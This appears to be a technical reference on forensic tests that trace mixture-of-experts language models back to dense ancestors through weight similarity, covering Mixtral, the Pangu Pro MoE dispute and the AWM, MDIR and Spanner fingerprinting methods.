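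Chance still can't explain seventy-three exact matches, and they also give an estimate of the ancestor's width. If two random samples of 1,024 have 73 members in common, the population they came from has about 1,024²/73, or 14,400, members. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both. An examiner who didn't know the ancestor could use this estimate to narrow the search to dense models with layers of roughly that width.

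All 128 experts together contain 131,072 neurons, so each original neuron appears in about nine experts. On average, the sampling would miss only one of the 14,336 neurons in a layer. An examiner could therefore recover nearly the whole dense layer, though not its original neuron order, by pooling the neurons of all the experts and grouping those that are nearly identical. Averaging each group would also reduce the effect of drift, since the copies trained in different experts.

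The developers tested four ways of starting the model. After equal training, the model scored 70.79 on GenEval, a test of how well images follow instructions, when it started from random weights. It scored 81.81 when only the attention weights were copied and 83.26 when sampled neurons were copied too. Re-initializing half of each expert's sampled weights reduced the score to 82.66. Copying attention weights accounted for 11 of the 12.5 points gained, so a developer might reasonably copy only those, and the experts would then contain nothing from the dense layers.

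### Splitting the weights by singular values

Two methods from 2026 use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices that are orthogonal to each other. Each rank-one matrix has a singular value that measures its size, and the squares of these values add up to the sum of the original matrix's squared entries.

Chu and colleagues use the decomposition to fit each expert to one kind of input. They run sample data through the dense model and group the vectors entering a feed-forward layer into clusters, one per expert. For each expert, they keep only the patterns in the layer's first matrix that matter most for its cluster, enough to account for at least 95% of the squared length of the matrix's output for that cluster. They copy the second matrix unchanged and initialize each router row to the center of its expert's cluster.

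The second matrix therefore has a parent similarity of 1. The first matrix's similarity is the square root of the share of its squared length that the kept patterns retain. If that share were 95%, the similarity would be 0.97. The similarity could be lower, because the 95% threshold applies to the output, not the weights. But Chu and colleagues always keep more than half of the patterns, so a matrix whose length is spread evenly over all the patterns would have a similarity above 0.71.

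The truncation slightly blends each neuron's incoming weights with those of other neurons but keeps the neurons in the same order, so it looks more like drift than re-initialization. The first matrix changes much more than the second, which is a better clue because there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to cause such a difference.

Shan and colleagues developed SPRI for training with little data. It adds a shared expert, which processes every token and starts as a complete copy of the dense layer. The other experts get exact copies of the gate and up matrices, so only their down matrices differ. In the main experiments, which used eight of these other experts, Shan and colleagues divided the down matrix's patterns into four blocks in order of size, assigned each block to two experts, and added a little noise to make the two differ. They then shrank each down matrix to one thousandth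 of the original's length.

At the start, each of the eight experts has a parent similarity of 1 in the gate and up matrices. In the down matrix, the similarity is the square root of the expert's block's share of the squared length. If the four blocks held 64%, 20%, 11% and 5%, the similarities would be 0.80, 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. Two experts with the same block would have nearly identical down matrices, while two with different blocks would have down matrices with a similarity of about 0.

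Training probably erases the pattern in the down matrices very early. If a typical weight in the dense matrix is 0.02, its counterpart in a SPRI expert starts at 0.00002, and one AdamW step at the peak learning rate Shan and colleagues used can move it by about that much. The pattern in the gate and up matrices should last much longer, since they stay frozen for the first tenth of training. Combining all three matrices into one score would give about 0.67 for a nearly untouched copy, so it is better to compare them separately, and the shared expert is the best place to start.

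In Shan and colleagues' tests on speech translation into 15 languages, SPRI averaged 22.24 BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 18.85 for Drop-Upcycling, 17.19 for plain copies and 19.66 for the fine-tuned dense model. The comparison may understate how well plain copying works, because all the upcycled models had a shared expert that was a full copy of the dense layer. According to the paper's equations, using plain copies as the other experts would make the layer initially produce twice the dense layer's output, whereas SPRI's tiny down matrices add almost nothing to the shared expert's output.

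### Building experts from several dense models

Branch-Train-MiX trains several copies of one dense model separately on different subjects, then combines them. Each copy's feed-forward layer becomes an expert, and the remaining weights, such as attention, are averaged over the copies.

Every expert then has two dense ancestors, the specialized copy it came from and the general model before that. Its similarity to the specialized copy is 1, and its similarity to the general model depends on how far that copy had drifted. The product rule should predict the similarity between sibling experts well, because Altaf found that changes from different kinds of data are almost at right angles. An examiner who had only the general model to compare would find much the same pattern as after ordinary upcycling.

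The averaged weights could reveal the difference. Suppose the attention weights in each of eight specialized copies have a similarity of 0.95 to those of the general model. If the copies changed independently, the average has a similarity of 0.99. A high similarity is only suggestive, though, since attention weights may also change less than experts in ordinary training.

*Nexus* (Gritsch, Zhang and colleagues) likewise builds experts from dense models, with a router that can accept new experts after the mixture has been trained. An expert added later has had less time to drift inside the mixture, so it may be more similar to its source than the older experts are to theirs. One unusually high similarity therefore doesn't prove that the whole mixture has had little training since it was built.

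Symphony-MoE, presented at AAAI 2026, combines dense models that need not share an ancestor. Each expert matches its own source, but experts whose sources have separate origins should not be very similar to each other. Because the method also reorders neurons, an examiner has to test several candidate ancestors and also search for the neuron order.

### Duplicating the experts of an existing mixture

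Expert Upcycling, the method of Dwivedi and colleagues, duplicates the experts of a trained mixture, so similar siblings can arise without any dense ancestor.

The developer can choose how many times to copy each expert, and the choice matters most when little training follows. One test doubled the number of experts from 32 to 64, then trained the model for a quarter as long as the original training. Copying every expert once closed 8.2% of the quality gap to a 64-expert model trained from scratch, while making more copies of the experts with the largest gradients closed 26.5%.

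Dwivedi and colleagues also tried to make the copies differ from the start by adding noise, re-initializing neurons and perturbing singular values, among other methods. None reduced the final loss by more than 0.001 compared with plain duplication. Across 65 runs, models that started with a higher loss tended to finish with a higher one (rank correlation 0.80). In this setting developers have good reason to use exact copies, so the traces of copying should be clear at first.

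Duplicating the experts of an existing mixture can leave exactly the same traces as sliced upcycling. If a developer makes eight copies of each expert in an eight-expert mixture, the 64 resulting experts form eight blocks of eight identical siblings, as they do with virtual groups. The two models have the same table of sibling similarity, even though the duplicated mixture may have no dense ancestor.

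Expert Upcycling initially gives copies of one expert the same router row, with small random changes only to an added bias. With virtual groups, copies of one slice start with different rows, and experts with the same row come from different slices. The examiner can look for this difference by checking whether the same pairs stand out in the tables of router and expert similarities. None of these studies measured how long this clue survives training, and Marco-MoE's zero-initialized routers would never have had it.

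A mixture can also be upcycled from a dense model and later expanded by duplicating its experts. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest converting a dense model into a moderately sized mixture first, then doubling the number of experts in later steps. Suppose eight upcycled experts have a parent similarity of 0.6 and a sibling similarity of 0.36 when the developer duplicates them. After more training, each of the 16 experts has a similarity of 0.9 to the expert it was copied from. Similarity to the dense parent is then 0.54. The two copies of each expert have a similarity of 0.81, and all other pairs have 0.29, which is 0.54 squared. The eight pairs far above 0.29 reveal the duplication, and the other 112 still point to the dense ancestor.

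### The predicted traces side by side

The table gives the predicted values before any further training.

| Method | Whole-matrix similarity to the ancestor | Neuron-level matches | Sibling similarity | Single dense ancestor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 1 | All, in place | 1 | Yes |
| Drop-Upcycling, r = 0.5 | 0.5 | Half near 1, half near 0, in place | 0.25 | Yes |
| Virtual groups, 8 slices × 8 copies | 1 with one slice, 0 with the others | All, in one block | 1 for 11% of pairs, 0 for the rest | Yes |
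| Marco-MoE (smaller model), if r = 0.5 | 0.5 with one slice, 0 with the others | Half, in one block | 0.25 for 12% of pairs, 0 for the rest | Yes |
| Mamoda2.5 | Near 0 by position | All 1,024, scattered | Near 0, with about 73 shared neurons | Yes |
| Cluster-aware Upcycling | First matrix below 1, second 1 | All, in place, slightly blended | First matrix below 1, second 1 | Yes |
| SPRI, excluding the shared expert | Gate and up 1, down lower | All, in place | Gate and up 1, down near 1 or 0 | Yes |
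| Branch-Train-MiX | Same as for the specialized copy | All, in place | Product of the two parent similarities | Yes, plus a direct parent for each expert |
| Assembly from unrelated models | 1 with its own source after reordering | All, mostly out of place | Near 0 between different sources | No |
| Expert Upcycling | No dense model to compare | None | 1 between copies, otherwise as in the old mixture | Not necessarily |

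Only random sampling and assembly from separate models always require neuron matching. A shuffle before copying would also require it. He and colleagues tested a shuffle that Qwen2's developers had proposed, again without any gain. Shuffling can add variety only when the developer also cuts the layer into slices or samples from it. For the other methods that start from a dense model, the examiner can compare neurons in their existing order, which takes less computation and can detect much weaker similarities. The comparison has to cover every slice and should treat each matrix separately.

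Expert Upcycling is the clearest exception to the rule that similar experts in a layer indicate a dense ancestor. A model assembled from several others is another exception if more than one expert comes from the same source, because each group of similar experts then has its own ancestor. Similarity among a few experts therefore proves only that those experts have a common source. A single dense ancestor is much more likely if nearly every pair of experts in a layer is similar.

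Low sibling similarity is equally weak evidence against upcycling. In a direct comparison, Mamoda2.5's experts would look unrelated even immediately after copying, as would most pairs of experts in Marco-MoE. Both models have a public dense ancestor, and comparing the experts with it is a far better test than comparing them with each other.

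## What the weights of released models show

Mixtral 8x7B is the best-studied released model that may have been upcycled. Its experts resemble one another, but they more closely resemble the feed-forward layers of Mistral 7B, a dense model that Mistral AI released a few months earlier. Lo and colleagues measured both similarities, then compared the experts in two models known to have started from random weights, DeepSeekMoE and xAI's Grok-1.

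### Mixtral beside two models trained from scratch

Mistral 7B's feed-forward layers have the same dimensions as Mixtral's experts, so an examiner can compare the two position by position. Lo and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of experts in a layer, separately for the gate, up and down matrices, and found similar patterns in all three.

| | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeekMoE | Grok-1 |
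|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Undisclosed | Random weights | Random weights |
| Experts compared per layer | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Neurons per expert | 14,336 | 1,408 | 32,768 |
| Sibling similarity | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Sibling similarity after the best reordering | Nearly unchanged | Around 0.01 | Around 0.01 |
| Agreement between old and new neuron order (Kendall's tau) | 0.75 | −0.0002 | −0.0003 |

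Mixtral's sibling similarity averages around 0.3, and its experts have a similarity of about 0.6 to Mistral 7B. Unrelated matrices of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.0001.

The three mixtures differ in developer, data and size, among other things, as well as in their starting points, so this comparison can't show on its own that copying caused Mixtral's high figures. But the controlled runs of Wei and colleagues support that explanation, since the figures for experts that started from random values stayed at zero throughout training.

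Mixtral's experts are much less alike than the fine-tuned copies that Huang and colleagues examined, which were still almost identical. But an upcycled model could plausibly have a similarity of 0.6 to its parent after substantial further training, since the similarity of NVIDIA's upcycled Nemotron 2B to its parent fell to between 0.6 and 0.7.

The known training history of DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 establishes that they were trained from scratch. Their near-zero figures would not prove this on their own, since some upcycling methods also produce dissimilar experts.

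### What reordering the neurons changed

In a few layers, Lo and colleagues also searched for the neuron order that made two experts most alike. They compared this order with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the share of neuron pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed. Mixtral's value of 0.75 means 87.5% of pairs kept their order and 12.5% reversed.

Tau also gives a rough estimate of how many neurons in one expert have their best match at the same position in another. If a share f of them do and the rest match at random positions, tau would be about (f² + 2f)/3. A tau of 0.75 then gives f = 0.80, or about four fifths of the neurons. Independent training would not produce such agreement.

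It is more surprising that a fifth of the neurons did not match. If every neuron had a similarity of 0.3 to its counterpart, the search should have paired nearly all of them correctly, because even a similarity of 0.1 is enough for random vectors of this length. Some neurons have probably drifted much further than the average. Large outlier channels could also have caused wrong matches, or the developer could have replaced about a tenth of each expert's neurons with random values at the start, which would leave 81% intact in both experts of a pair. The cosines of individual neurons would help distinguish these cases, but Lo and colleagues report only the overall figures.

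In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, reordering raised the similarities substantially, but only to around 0.01, a figure Lo and colleagues give as a power of ten. By the formulas for random vectors, the same search would raise the similarity of unrelated matrices to about 0.07 for experts the size of DeepSeekMoE's and 0.05 for experts the size of Grok-1's. The increase is no more than chance would produce, so the search gives no sign of copies with shuffled neurons.

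### Deep layers and Expert 3

Mixtral's experts are less alike in the deeper layers, especially from the 22nd to the 30th, and more alike again in the last layer. Their similarity to Mistral 7B is also lower in those deep layers. Under the product rule, the two similarities should fall together. For example, if parent similarity dropped from 0.6 to 0.5, sibling similarity would drop from 0.36 to 0.25.

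This pattern could have arisen even if the developer treated the deep layers like the others. Lo and colleagues trained six models from scratch, each with 3.6 billion weights and 24 layers, on about 120 billion tokens. One model had experts in every layer, and the others each had one ordinary feed-forward layer. The average benchmark score was 39.8 with experts in every layer, 39.4 when the ordinary layer was the first, 38.0 when it was the 18th and 38.9 when it was the last. Deep layers other than the last thus seem to benefit most from having several different experts, so training may push copied experts further apart there. The evidence is modest, because Lo and colleagues trained each design only once and the scores differ by less than two points.

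The rise in similarity between experts in the last layer is also weak evidence of copying. In DeepSeekMoE, which was not initialized from a dense model, the experts' outputs were much more alike in the last layer than in earlier ones. The last layer's task may favor similar experts however they were initialized.

In some Mixtral layers, one expert is less similar to all the others, which appears as a dark cross in a chart of the similarities. Lo and colleagues found that this expert is usually also less similar to the dense model, Mistral 7B, than the other experts are. The product rule predicts this pattern for an expert that has drifted further from a common ancestor. If seven experts have a parent similarity of 0.6 and the eighth has 0.4, the eighth should have a similarity of 0.24 to the others, while they have 0.36 among themselves. An expert that had started from random values would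 have a similarity close to zero to both the other experts and Mistral 7B.

The odd expert is most often Expert 3. Expert numbers are as arbitrary as neuron numbers, so if the odd expert arose independently in each layer, it would be Expert 3 in only about one layer in eight. Lo and colleagues suggest that Expert 3 learned something unusual, but they don't give a count, so it is hard to say how far the pattern exceeds chance. If the pattern is real, it suggests that nobody renumbered the experts separately in each layer before release, because that would have spread the odd experts across all eight numbers.

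Mixtral's router also chose the odd experts less often than the others and gave them lower scores, at least on the prompt of about 64 tokens that Lo and colleagues used. These experts had moved further from their ancestor than the others had, although an expert that processes fewer tokens might be expected to stay closer. A possible reason is that AdamW still moves them in nearly full-sized steps, while their noisier gradients do less to preserve the inherited weights.

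### Mistral 7B as the ancestor

Lo and colleagues conjecture that Mistral AI upcycled Mixtral from Mistral 7B by copying the dense model's feed-forward layers into all the experts. The company's paper on Mixtral, by Jiang and colleagues, describes each expert as a standard transformer feed-forward block. This design makes copying possible but doesn't show that it happened.

The similarities support the conjecture in more detail than Lo and colleagues describe. The experts are about twice as similar to Mistral 7B as they are to each other. If Mistral 7B were just another descendant of the experts' ancestor and had drifted about as far from it as they did, it should be no more similar to them than they are to each other. The extra similarity puts Mistral 7B near the center of the group, where the ancestor should be.

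The product rule shows how near. If the experts and Mistral 7B drifted independently from a common source, each expert's similarity to that source is the square root of the sibling similarity. Dividing the experts' similarity to Mistral 7B by this root gives m, the similarity between Mistral 7B and the source. With a sibling similarity of 0.36 and a similarity of 0.6 to Mistral 7B, m is exactly 1. With a sibling similarity of 0.4, m is 0.95. The average of 0.3 gives 1.10, which is impossible for a cosine but close enough to 1 for rounding to explain, since "about 0.6" could mean 0.55. Even the unfavorable combination of 0.55 with Mistral 7B and 0.4 between siblings gives 0.87. The source's feed-forward weights must therefore have been very similar to those of Mistral 7B. (This calculation is this reference's own.)

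### Other explanations for Mixtral's figures

One alternative is that Mistral AI trained both models from the same random weights, without copying any trained layers. Zhang and Goldstein count models with the same random start as related, and their test found clear matches between them, so a positive result from that kind of test doesn't rule out this explanation.

For a shared random start to explain why all eight experts resemble Mistral 7B, the company would have had to copy one set of random weights into every expert. Developers normally give each expert its own random values, in which case at most one expert per layer could share its start with Mistral 7B. With a shared start, the value of m near 1 calculated above would also mean that Mistral 7B had hardly moved from its random weights during training. The only way to avoid that conclusion is to assume that Mistral 7B's changes were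 much more like each expert's than the experts' changes were like one another. There is no obvious reason for that, because the experts trained together in one network.

An earlier checkpoint of Mistral 7B is harder to exclude as the source of the experts. In that case, m would be the similarity between that checkpoint and the released model. A value of at least 0.87 rules out an early checkpoint whose weights still had far to move, but not a late one, because weights usually change little near the end of training. A version that the company had trained slightly further than the public release would also fit. In either case, the experts would still come from a trained dense model, and the estimate of inherited compute would change only by the training between the two versions.

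The company might also have duplicated the experts of a smaller mixture. If it had copied each of four experts once, four of the 28 pairs in every layer should stand out. Lo and colleagues describe dark crosses in the similarity charts, but no such bright pairs. The company could have duplicated the experts too early to leave a visible pattern. Suppose each of the four original experts had a similarity of b to Mistral 7B at that point. Pairs copied from the same expert would then be more alike than other pairs by a factor of 1/b². For all pairs to stay within the usual range of 0.2 to 0.4, this factor could be at most two, so b would have to be at least about 0.7. The company would still have started from copies of Mistral 7B, because nothing else explains why all eight experts resemble it.

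The similarities alone don't show whether Mixtral's experts descend from Mistral 7B or the reverse. If eight experts have a similarity of 0.3 to one another, their average has a similarity of 0.62 to each of them, almost the same as the measured figure for Mistral 7B. Averaging Mixtral's experts would therefore produce a dense layer about as similar to them as Mistral 7B's is. Descent from Mixtral to Mistral 7B is less likely because Mistral AI published Mistral 7B before Mixtral, and Lo and colleagues list it as trained from scratch.

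Finally, two models from one company might resemble each other because the company used similar data and methods. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) provides a check on this, using attention weights instead of experts. It applies a test called AWM, which pairs up two models' layers and scores the similarity of their attention weights from 0 to 1. Mixtral and version 0.3 of Mistral 7B scored 0.67. Nine other pairs of models of different sizes from one series, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B, scored between 0.0007 and 0.084, and 27 pairs from different developers all scored below 0.01. Shared methods evidently don't produce a score as high as 0.67, so Mixtral and Mistral 7B have a common origin beyond their developer's usual practice.

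This evidence makes upcycling from Mistral 7B, or from a version very close to it, by far the most likely explanation. The main weakness in the evidence is that the published expert similarities are approximate ranges across many layers. A layer-by-layer table of parent and sibling similarities would test the product rule much more strictly, and Mistral AI's published weights are enough to compute one.

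### Similar outputs from dissimilar weights

Lo and colleagues also compared the outputs of all the experts in a layer for the same token. They first ran text through each model normally and stored the output of every layer. They then fed each layer its usual input again, but had all of its experts process every token instead of only the experts the router had chosen.

Grok-1's experts produced highly similar outputs for every token in a short test phrase, even though their weights had similarities near zero. Lo and colleagues suggest that each expert is large enough to learn nearly everything the layer needs, so all eight end up doing similar work. Experts can therefore behave alike without having been copied. This also weakens the study's conclusion that training from scratch makes experts more diverse, because Grok-1's experts appear to be diverse only in their weights, not in what they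 compute.

Outputs would also mislead an examiner about Mixtral's parentage. The weights of Mixtral's experts are more similar to Mistral 7B's than to each other's, but their outputs are more similar to each other's than to Mistral 7B's. The odd experts' weights are less similar to Mistral 7B's than the other experts' weights are, but their outputs for the short phrase were often more similar. An examiner with only the outputs would have little reason to place Mistral 7B at the center of the group.

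Activity inside the experts is more informative because it can be compared neuron by neuron. For every neuron, Lo and colleagues recorded the output of the gate matrix after the function Act. In Mixtral, neurons with the same number in different experts often responded with similar strength to the same token. This rarely happened in DeepSeekMoE. The match in position is evidence of copying, because training from separate random weights would not give the same role to the same neuron number. Two experts can learn to produce the same total output in many ways, so a match in total output is not evidence of copying.

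Similar router rows are not good evidence either. The similarities between Mixtral's router rows are 0.2 to 0.4, the same range as between its experts. But the standard recipe doesn't initialize the router from the dense model, and a shift shared by all the rows could create this similarity without affecting the output. In both Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, experts with similar router rows also tended to have similar average gate rows. This relationship was slightly stronger in DeepSeekMoE (40% of the variation explained) than in Mixtral (33%), so it can't be a sign of upcycling.

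### The Pangu Pro MoE dispute

In July 2025, a group called the Honest AGI Community claimed that Huawei had upcycled its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's dense model Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, computed the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four kinds of attention matrix and correlated these values between the two models. The correlation averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The statistic is much weaker evidence than neuron matching, because a standard deviation measures only how widely the weights are spread, not where each one is in the matrix.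 The lists (1, −1, 2, −2) and (2, −2, −1, 1) have the same standard deviation but a cosine similarity of 0.

Models with no common ancestor can also score very high on this kind of statistic. When Chen and colleagues applied their version to 27 pairs of models from different developers, five pairs scored above 0.927, with the highest score, 0.956, going to Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's 7B model. Chen and colleagues' scores for unrelated models are generally higher than those of Yoon and colleagues, so the two calculations may differ in detail. But even within Chen and colleagues' results, the statistic was nearly the same for Mistral 7B and Mixtral (0.986) as for Llama 2 7B and 13B (0.984), although AWM gave the first pair 0.67 and the second 0.01.

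The statistic works well for easier cases. Zhang and Goldstein report that it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly on LeaFBench, a set of models with known relationships. But many derived models have had only light further training, and Chen and colleagues found that such models score at least 0.997 with their originals. Pangu's score of 0.927 is well below that, in a range where heavily retrained descendants and unrelated models can overlap.

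Other reports about the dispute don't settle it. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code, but a lab can reuse code without reusing weights. According to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, a former employee alleged that the model reused parts of Qwen. Zhang and Goldstein still listed the model's origin as unclear in 2026.

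Huawei published Pangu's weights, so an examiner can compare its experts' neurons directly with those of Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon and colleagues also compared the feed-forward layers, but only by how widely their weights were spread. If many neurons in each expert matched neurons in the corresponding Qwen layer, far more than in unrelated models, it would be strong evidence of a common origin. Finding no matches would be less conclusive, because Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to Huawei's documentation. That is far more than in any run where researchers have measured how long traces of copying last.

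## Tests of whole-model descent on upcycled models

Neuron matching needs a suspected ancestor, and there are many candidates. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed about 442,000 text-generation models in November 2026. An examiner can narrow the search with quicker tests that compare two whole models and return one number. Three such tests, AWM, MDIR and Spanner, need only the weights, and their developers have tried each on upcycled models. Each test uses different parts of the model, which limits what it can prove about the experts.

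### Rotating the hidden state

A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its neurons and also rotate its hidden state, the token vector that passes from block to block. A rotation mixes the channels but preserves lengths and angles. If the developer applies the same rotation to the embeddings and to every weight vector that reads from or writes to the hidden state, the model's output stays the same.

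For example, in a model with two channels, the token vector (3, 1) and the gate row (1, 0) have a dot product of 3. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns the token vector into (1.41, 2.83) and the gate row into (0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still 3. With thousands of channels, a random rotation reduces the cosine between the old and new weights to almost 0, and no reordering of channels or neurons restores it.

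Normalization layers can interfere with this, because they multiply each channel by its own learned factor, and a rotation mixes channels with different factors. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *AWM* that reordering channels, flipping their signs and scaling them all equally can pass through these layers, and argue that other changes generally can't. But any rotation can pass through if a developer first multiplies the learned factors into the next weight matrix and sets them all to 1. Ritch uses this step in Spanner so that rotations don't affect the measured distance.

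### AWM

AWM ("accurate weight-matrix fingerprint") first undoes any reordering of the channels, then compares the query and key matrices, the parts of attention that determine which other tokens each token draws on.

1. Take the embeddings of the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and compute the cosine between every channel of one model and every channel of the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of channels with the largest total cosine, ignoring signs. (This is the same assignment problem as in neuron matching.) A negative cosine in a chosen pair means that the channel's sign has changed.
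3. Reorder the first model's channels and flip their signs to match the second.
4. In each layer, compute the Gram matrix of the query weights, which shows how similarly they treat each pair of channels. Compare the two models' Gram matrices, and do the same for the key weights.
5. Average the absolute similarities over all layers.

The result is close to 0 for unrelated models and 1 for identical ones. Step 4 uses a version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where even unrelated matrices look alike. With this version, upcycled models and their ancestors scored on average 292 standard deviations above unrelated pairs, compared with 15 for ordinary CKA.

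About 100 shared tokens are enough for the first step. AWM should miss a copy with a rotated hidden state, because pairing channels can't undo a rotation. AWM scored perfectly when Zeng and colleagues tested rotations on five dense models, but by their analysis those rotations act on the queries and keys inside attention, and CKA is invariant to them by design.

### MDIR

Zhang and Goldstein's method, Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction (MDIR), also begins with the embeddings of shared tokens, but it searches first for a rotation and then for a reordering.

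1. Find the rotation U that brings one model's embeddings as close as possible to the other's. (U may include reflections.)
2. Find the reordering of channels that is closest to U, and add up the entries of U at the chosen positions. The total, c, can be at most n, the number of channels.
3. Bound the probability of so close a match between unrelated models by n! × exp(−c²/2). The factor n! allows for the search over all possible reorderings.
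4. If the match is significant, apply the reordering to the remaining matrices and repeat the comparison there.

For Alibaba's mixture-of-experts model Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and the dense model Qwen1.5-1.8B, the bound was 10 to the power −361,049. Both models have 2,048 channels, so solving the formula for c gives about 1,300, or 63% of the maximum. A match would become significant at a c of about 165. The best reordering left every channel in its place, so Alibaba evidently didn't rearrange the channels before upcycling. Zhang and Goldstein also correctly linked a larger upcycled model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, to Qwen2-7B.

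If someone has rotated the hidden state, U won't resemble any reordering, and testing the embeddings gives no significant result. The examiner can then use U itself to align the attention matrices and test those.

### What the p-value assumes

The formula treats every rotation as equally likely when two models are unrelated. Zhang and Goldstein prove this for embeddings with independent, normally distributed entries, which describes a model before training. Training could break the assumption because AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the channels aren't interchangeable. Two unrelated models may each develop a few outlier channels, which the search then pairs with one another.

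This can't explain the result for Qwen1.5-MoE. Each pair of channels adds at most 1 to c, so ten pairs of outliers would add at most 10, while the measured value is more than 1,100 above the minimum for significance. Evidence from other models also supports the method. On LeaFBench, a benchmark of known relationships, classification was perfect at any threshold between 0.001 and 10^−125,105.

The p-value's exponent is a poor measure of how closely two models are related, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of channels. A model with twice as many channels as Qwen1.5-MoE and the same 63% alignment would have an exponent about four times as large. A tiny p-value rules out independent random starting weights, but it doesn't measure how much of the model the developer copied.

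### Hiding a match with noise

Zhang and Goldstein also tried to hide two dense models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B, by adding random noise to their embeddings. They compared each noisy model with its original and measured the noisy model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

| Size of the noise relative to the weights | Llama: c as a share of its maximum | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: c as a share of its maximum | Qwen: MMLU |
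|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54.1% | 1 | 50.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 51.3% | 0.9998 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 0.992 | 26.0% | 0.998 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 0.931 | 24.9% | 0.982 | 25.7% |

Adding noise as large as the weights reduced both models to little better than guessing but barely changed the match. Comparing two channels involves summing over the whole vocabulary, so independent noise in each token's embedding mostly cancels.

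The experiment shows only that a crude disguise fails. Neither model had experts, the noise affected only the embeddings, and there was no further training. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method might miss some combinations of output-preserving changes.

### Spanner

Ritch's Spanner is the only one of the three tests whose published procedure covers experts. It works as follows.

1. Multiply the learned factors of each normalization layer into the neighboring matrices.
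2. Keep the embeddings and output-layer weights for the tokens that all the compared models share.
3. Summarize each attention layer and each feed-forward layer in a few tables with one row and one column per channel. For a feed-forward layer, one table records the directions its neurons read from, another the directions they write to, and a third how reading and writing go together. Each table is a sum over neurons. In a mixture-of-experts layer the sum covers the neurons of all the experts, and the router is left out.
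4. Use the embeddings and output weights to convert each table from channels to tokens. A rotation of the hidden state changes the tables and the embeddings in opposite ways, so it cancels.
5. Compress the tables for each layer into a list of numbers. The lists for all the layers of a model span a subspace, and the distance between two models is the angle between their subspaces.

If a developer removes 4 of a model's 28 layers, for example, the smaller model's subspace lies within the larger one's. The cosine of the angle is √(24/28), which gives a distance of 0.388, the value Ritch measured. Duplicating layers doesn't change the distance.

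Summing over experts makes this test well suited to upcycled models. Eight exact copies of a feed-forward layer produce tables eight times as large as the original's, and Spanner removes the factor of eight by scaling. Independent drift in the experts also partly averages out. If each expert's neurons have a cosine of 0.6 with the ancestor's, the tables for a single expert would have a cosine of about 0.36 with the ancestor's tables, but the tables for eight experts together would have one of about 0.74. (This estimate treats the weights as random and ignores the conversion to tokens.)

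In a small direct test of a mixture, Ritch combined four versions of Qwen3-0.6B into one model and measured distances of 0.006 to 0.047.

### The AWM benchmark

Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark that Ritch later used for Spanner. It has 60 related pairs, ten each for ordinary fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, extension to images or sound, and upcycling. The 90 unrelated pairs are every pair among ten models with about 7 billion weights and every pair among ten models with about 13 billion.

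The usual summary score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair looks more similar than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A test no better than chance scores 0.5. The last column of the table gives the number of upcycled pairs that each method detected with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. With 90 unrelated pairs, that limit allows no false positives, because even one would be a rate of 1.1%.

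| Method | What it compares | AUROC, all 150 pairs | Upcycled pairs found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Query and key weights | 1.000 | 10 |
| Spanner | Attention and feed-forward weights, including experts | 0.991 | 10 |
| HuRef | Combinations of attention weights | 0.957 | 9 |
| Yoon and colleagues' statistic | Spread of the attention weights | 0.957 | 8 |
| REEF | Activations on sample text | 0.778 | 0 |

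HuRef (2024) does well on upcycled models but misses many related pairs after long continued pretraining. REEF (2025) fails on upcycled models because it measures some similarity between nearly all models. Unrelated pairs averaged more than 0.4 on its scale of 0 to 1, and some scored above 0.95. Its AUROC on upcycled pairs alone was 0.508, no better than chance.

Spanner missed two related pairs, and neither was upcycled. One pair included Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training the smaller model to imitate larger ones. AWM gave this pair its lowest score for any related pair, about 0.04, compared with at most 0.015 for any unrelated pair. The other miss is probably a labeling error. The benchmark lists Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, but Ritch found that its model card lists a different parent and that AWM's code uses another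 model in its place. AWM's near-perfect score for the listed pair is therefore probably for that other model.

### The ten upcycled pairs

Zeng and colleagues score each related pair by how many standard deviations its similarity lies above the average for unrelated pairs. Readers can convert these scores back into similarities using the figures they give for unrelated and identical models.

| Upcycled model | Ancestor in the benchmark | AWM, standard deviations | AWM similarity | HuRef, standard deviations |
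|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-MoE v1 3.5B (4/16), two versions | Llama 2 7B | 332 | 0.94 | 24.6 |
| LLaMA-MoE v1 3.5B (2/8), two versions | Llama 2 7B | 332 | 0.94 | 24.9 |
| LLaMA-MoE v1 3.0B (2/16), two versions | Llama 2 7B | 326 | 0.92 | 21.6 |
| LLaMA-MoE v2 | Llama 3 8B | 332 | 0.94 | 42.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | Mistral 7B | 239 | 0.67 | 8.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen-1.8B | 173 | 0.49 | 4.0 |
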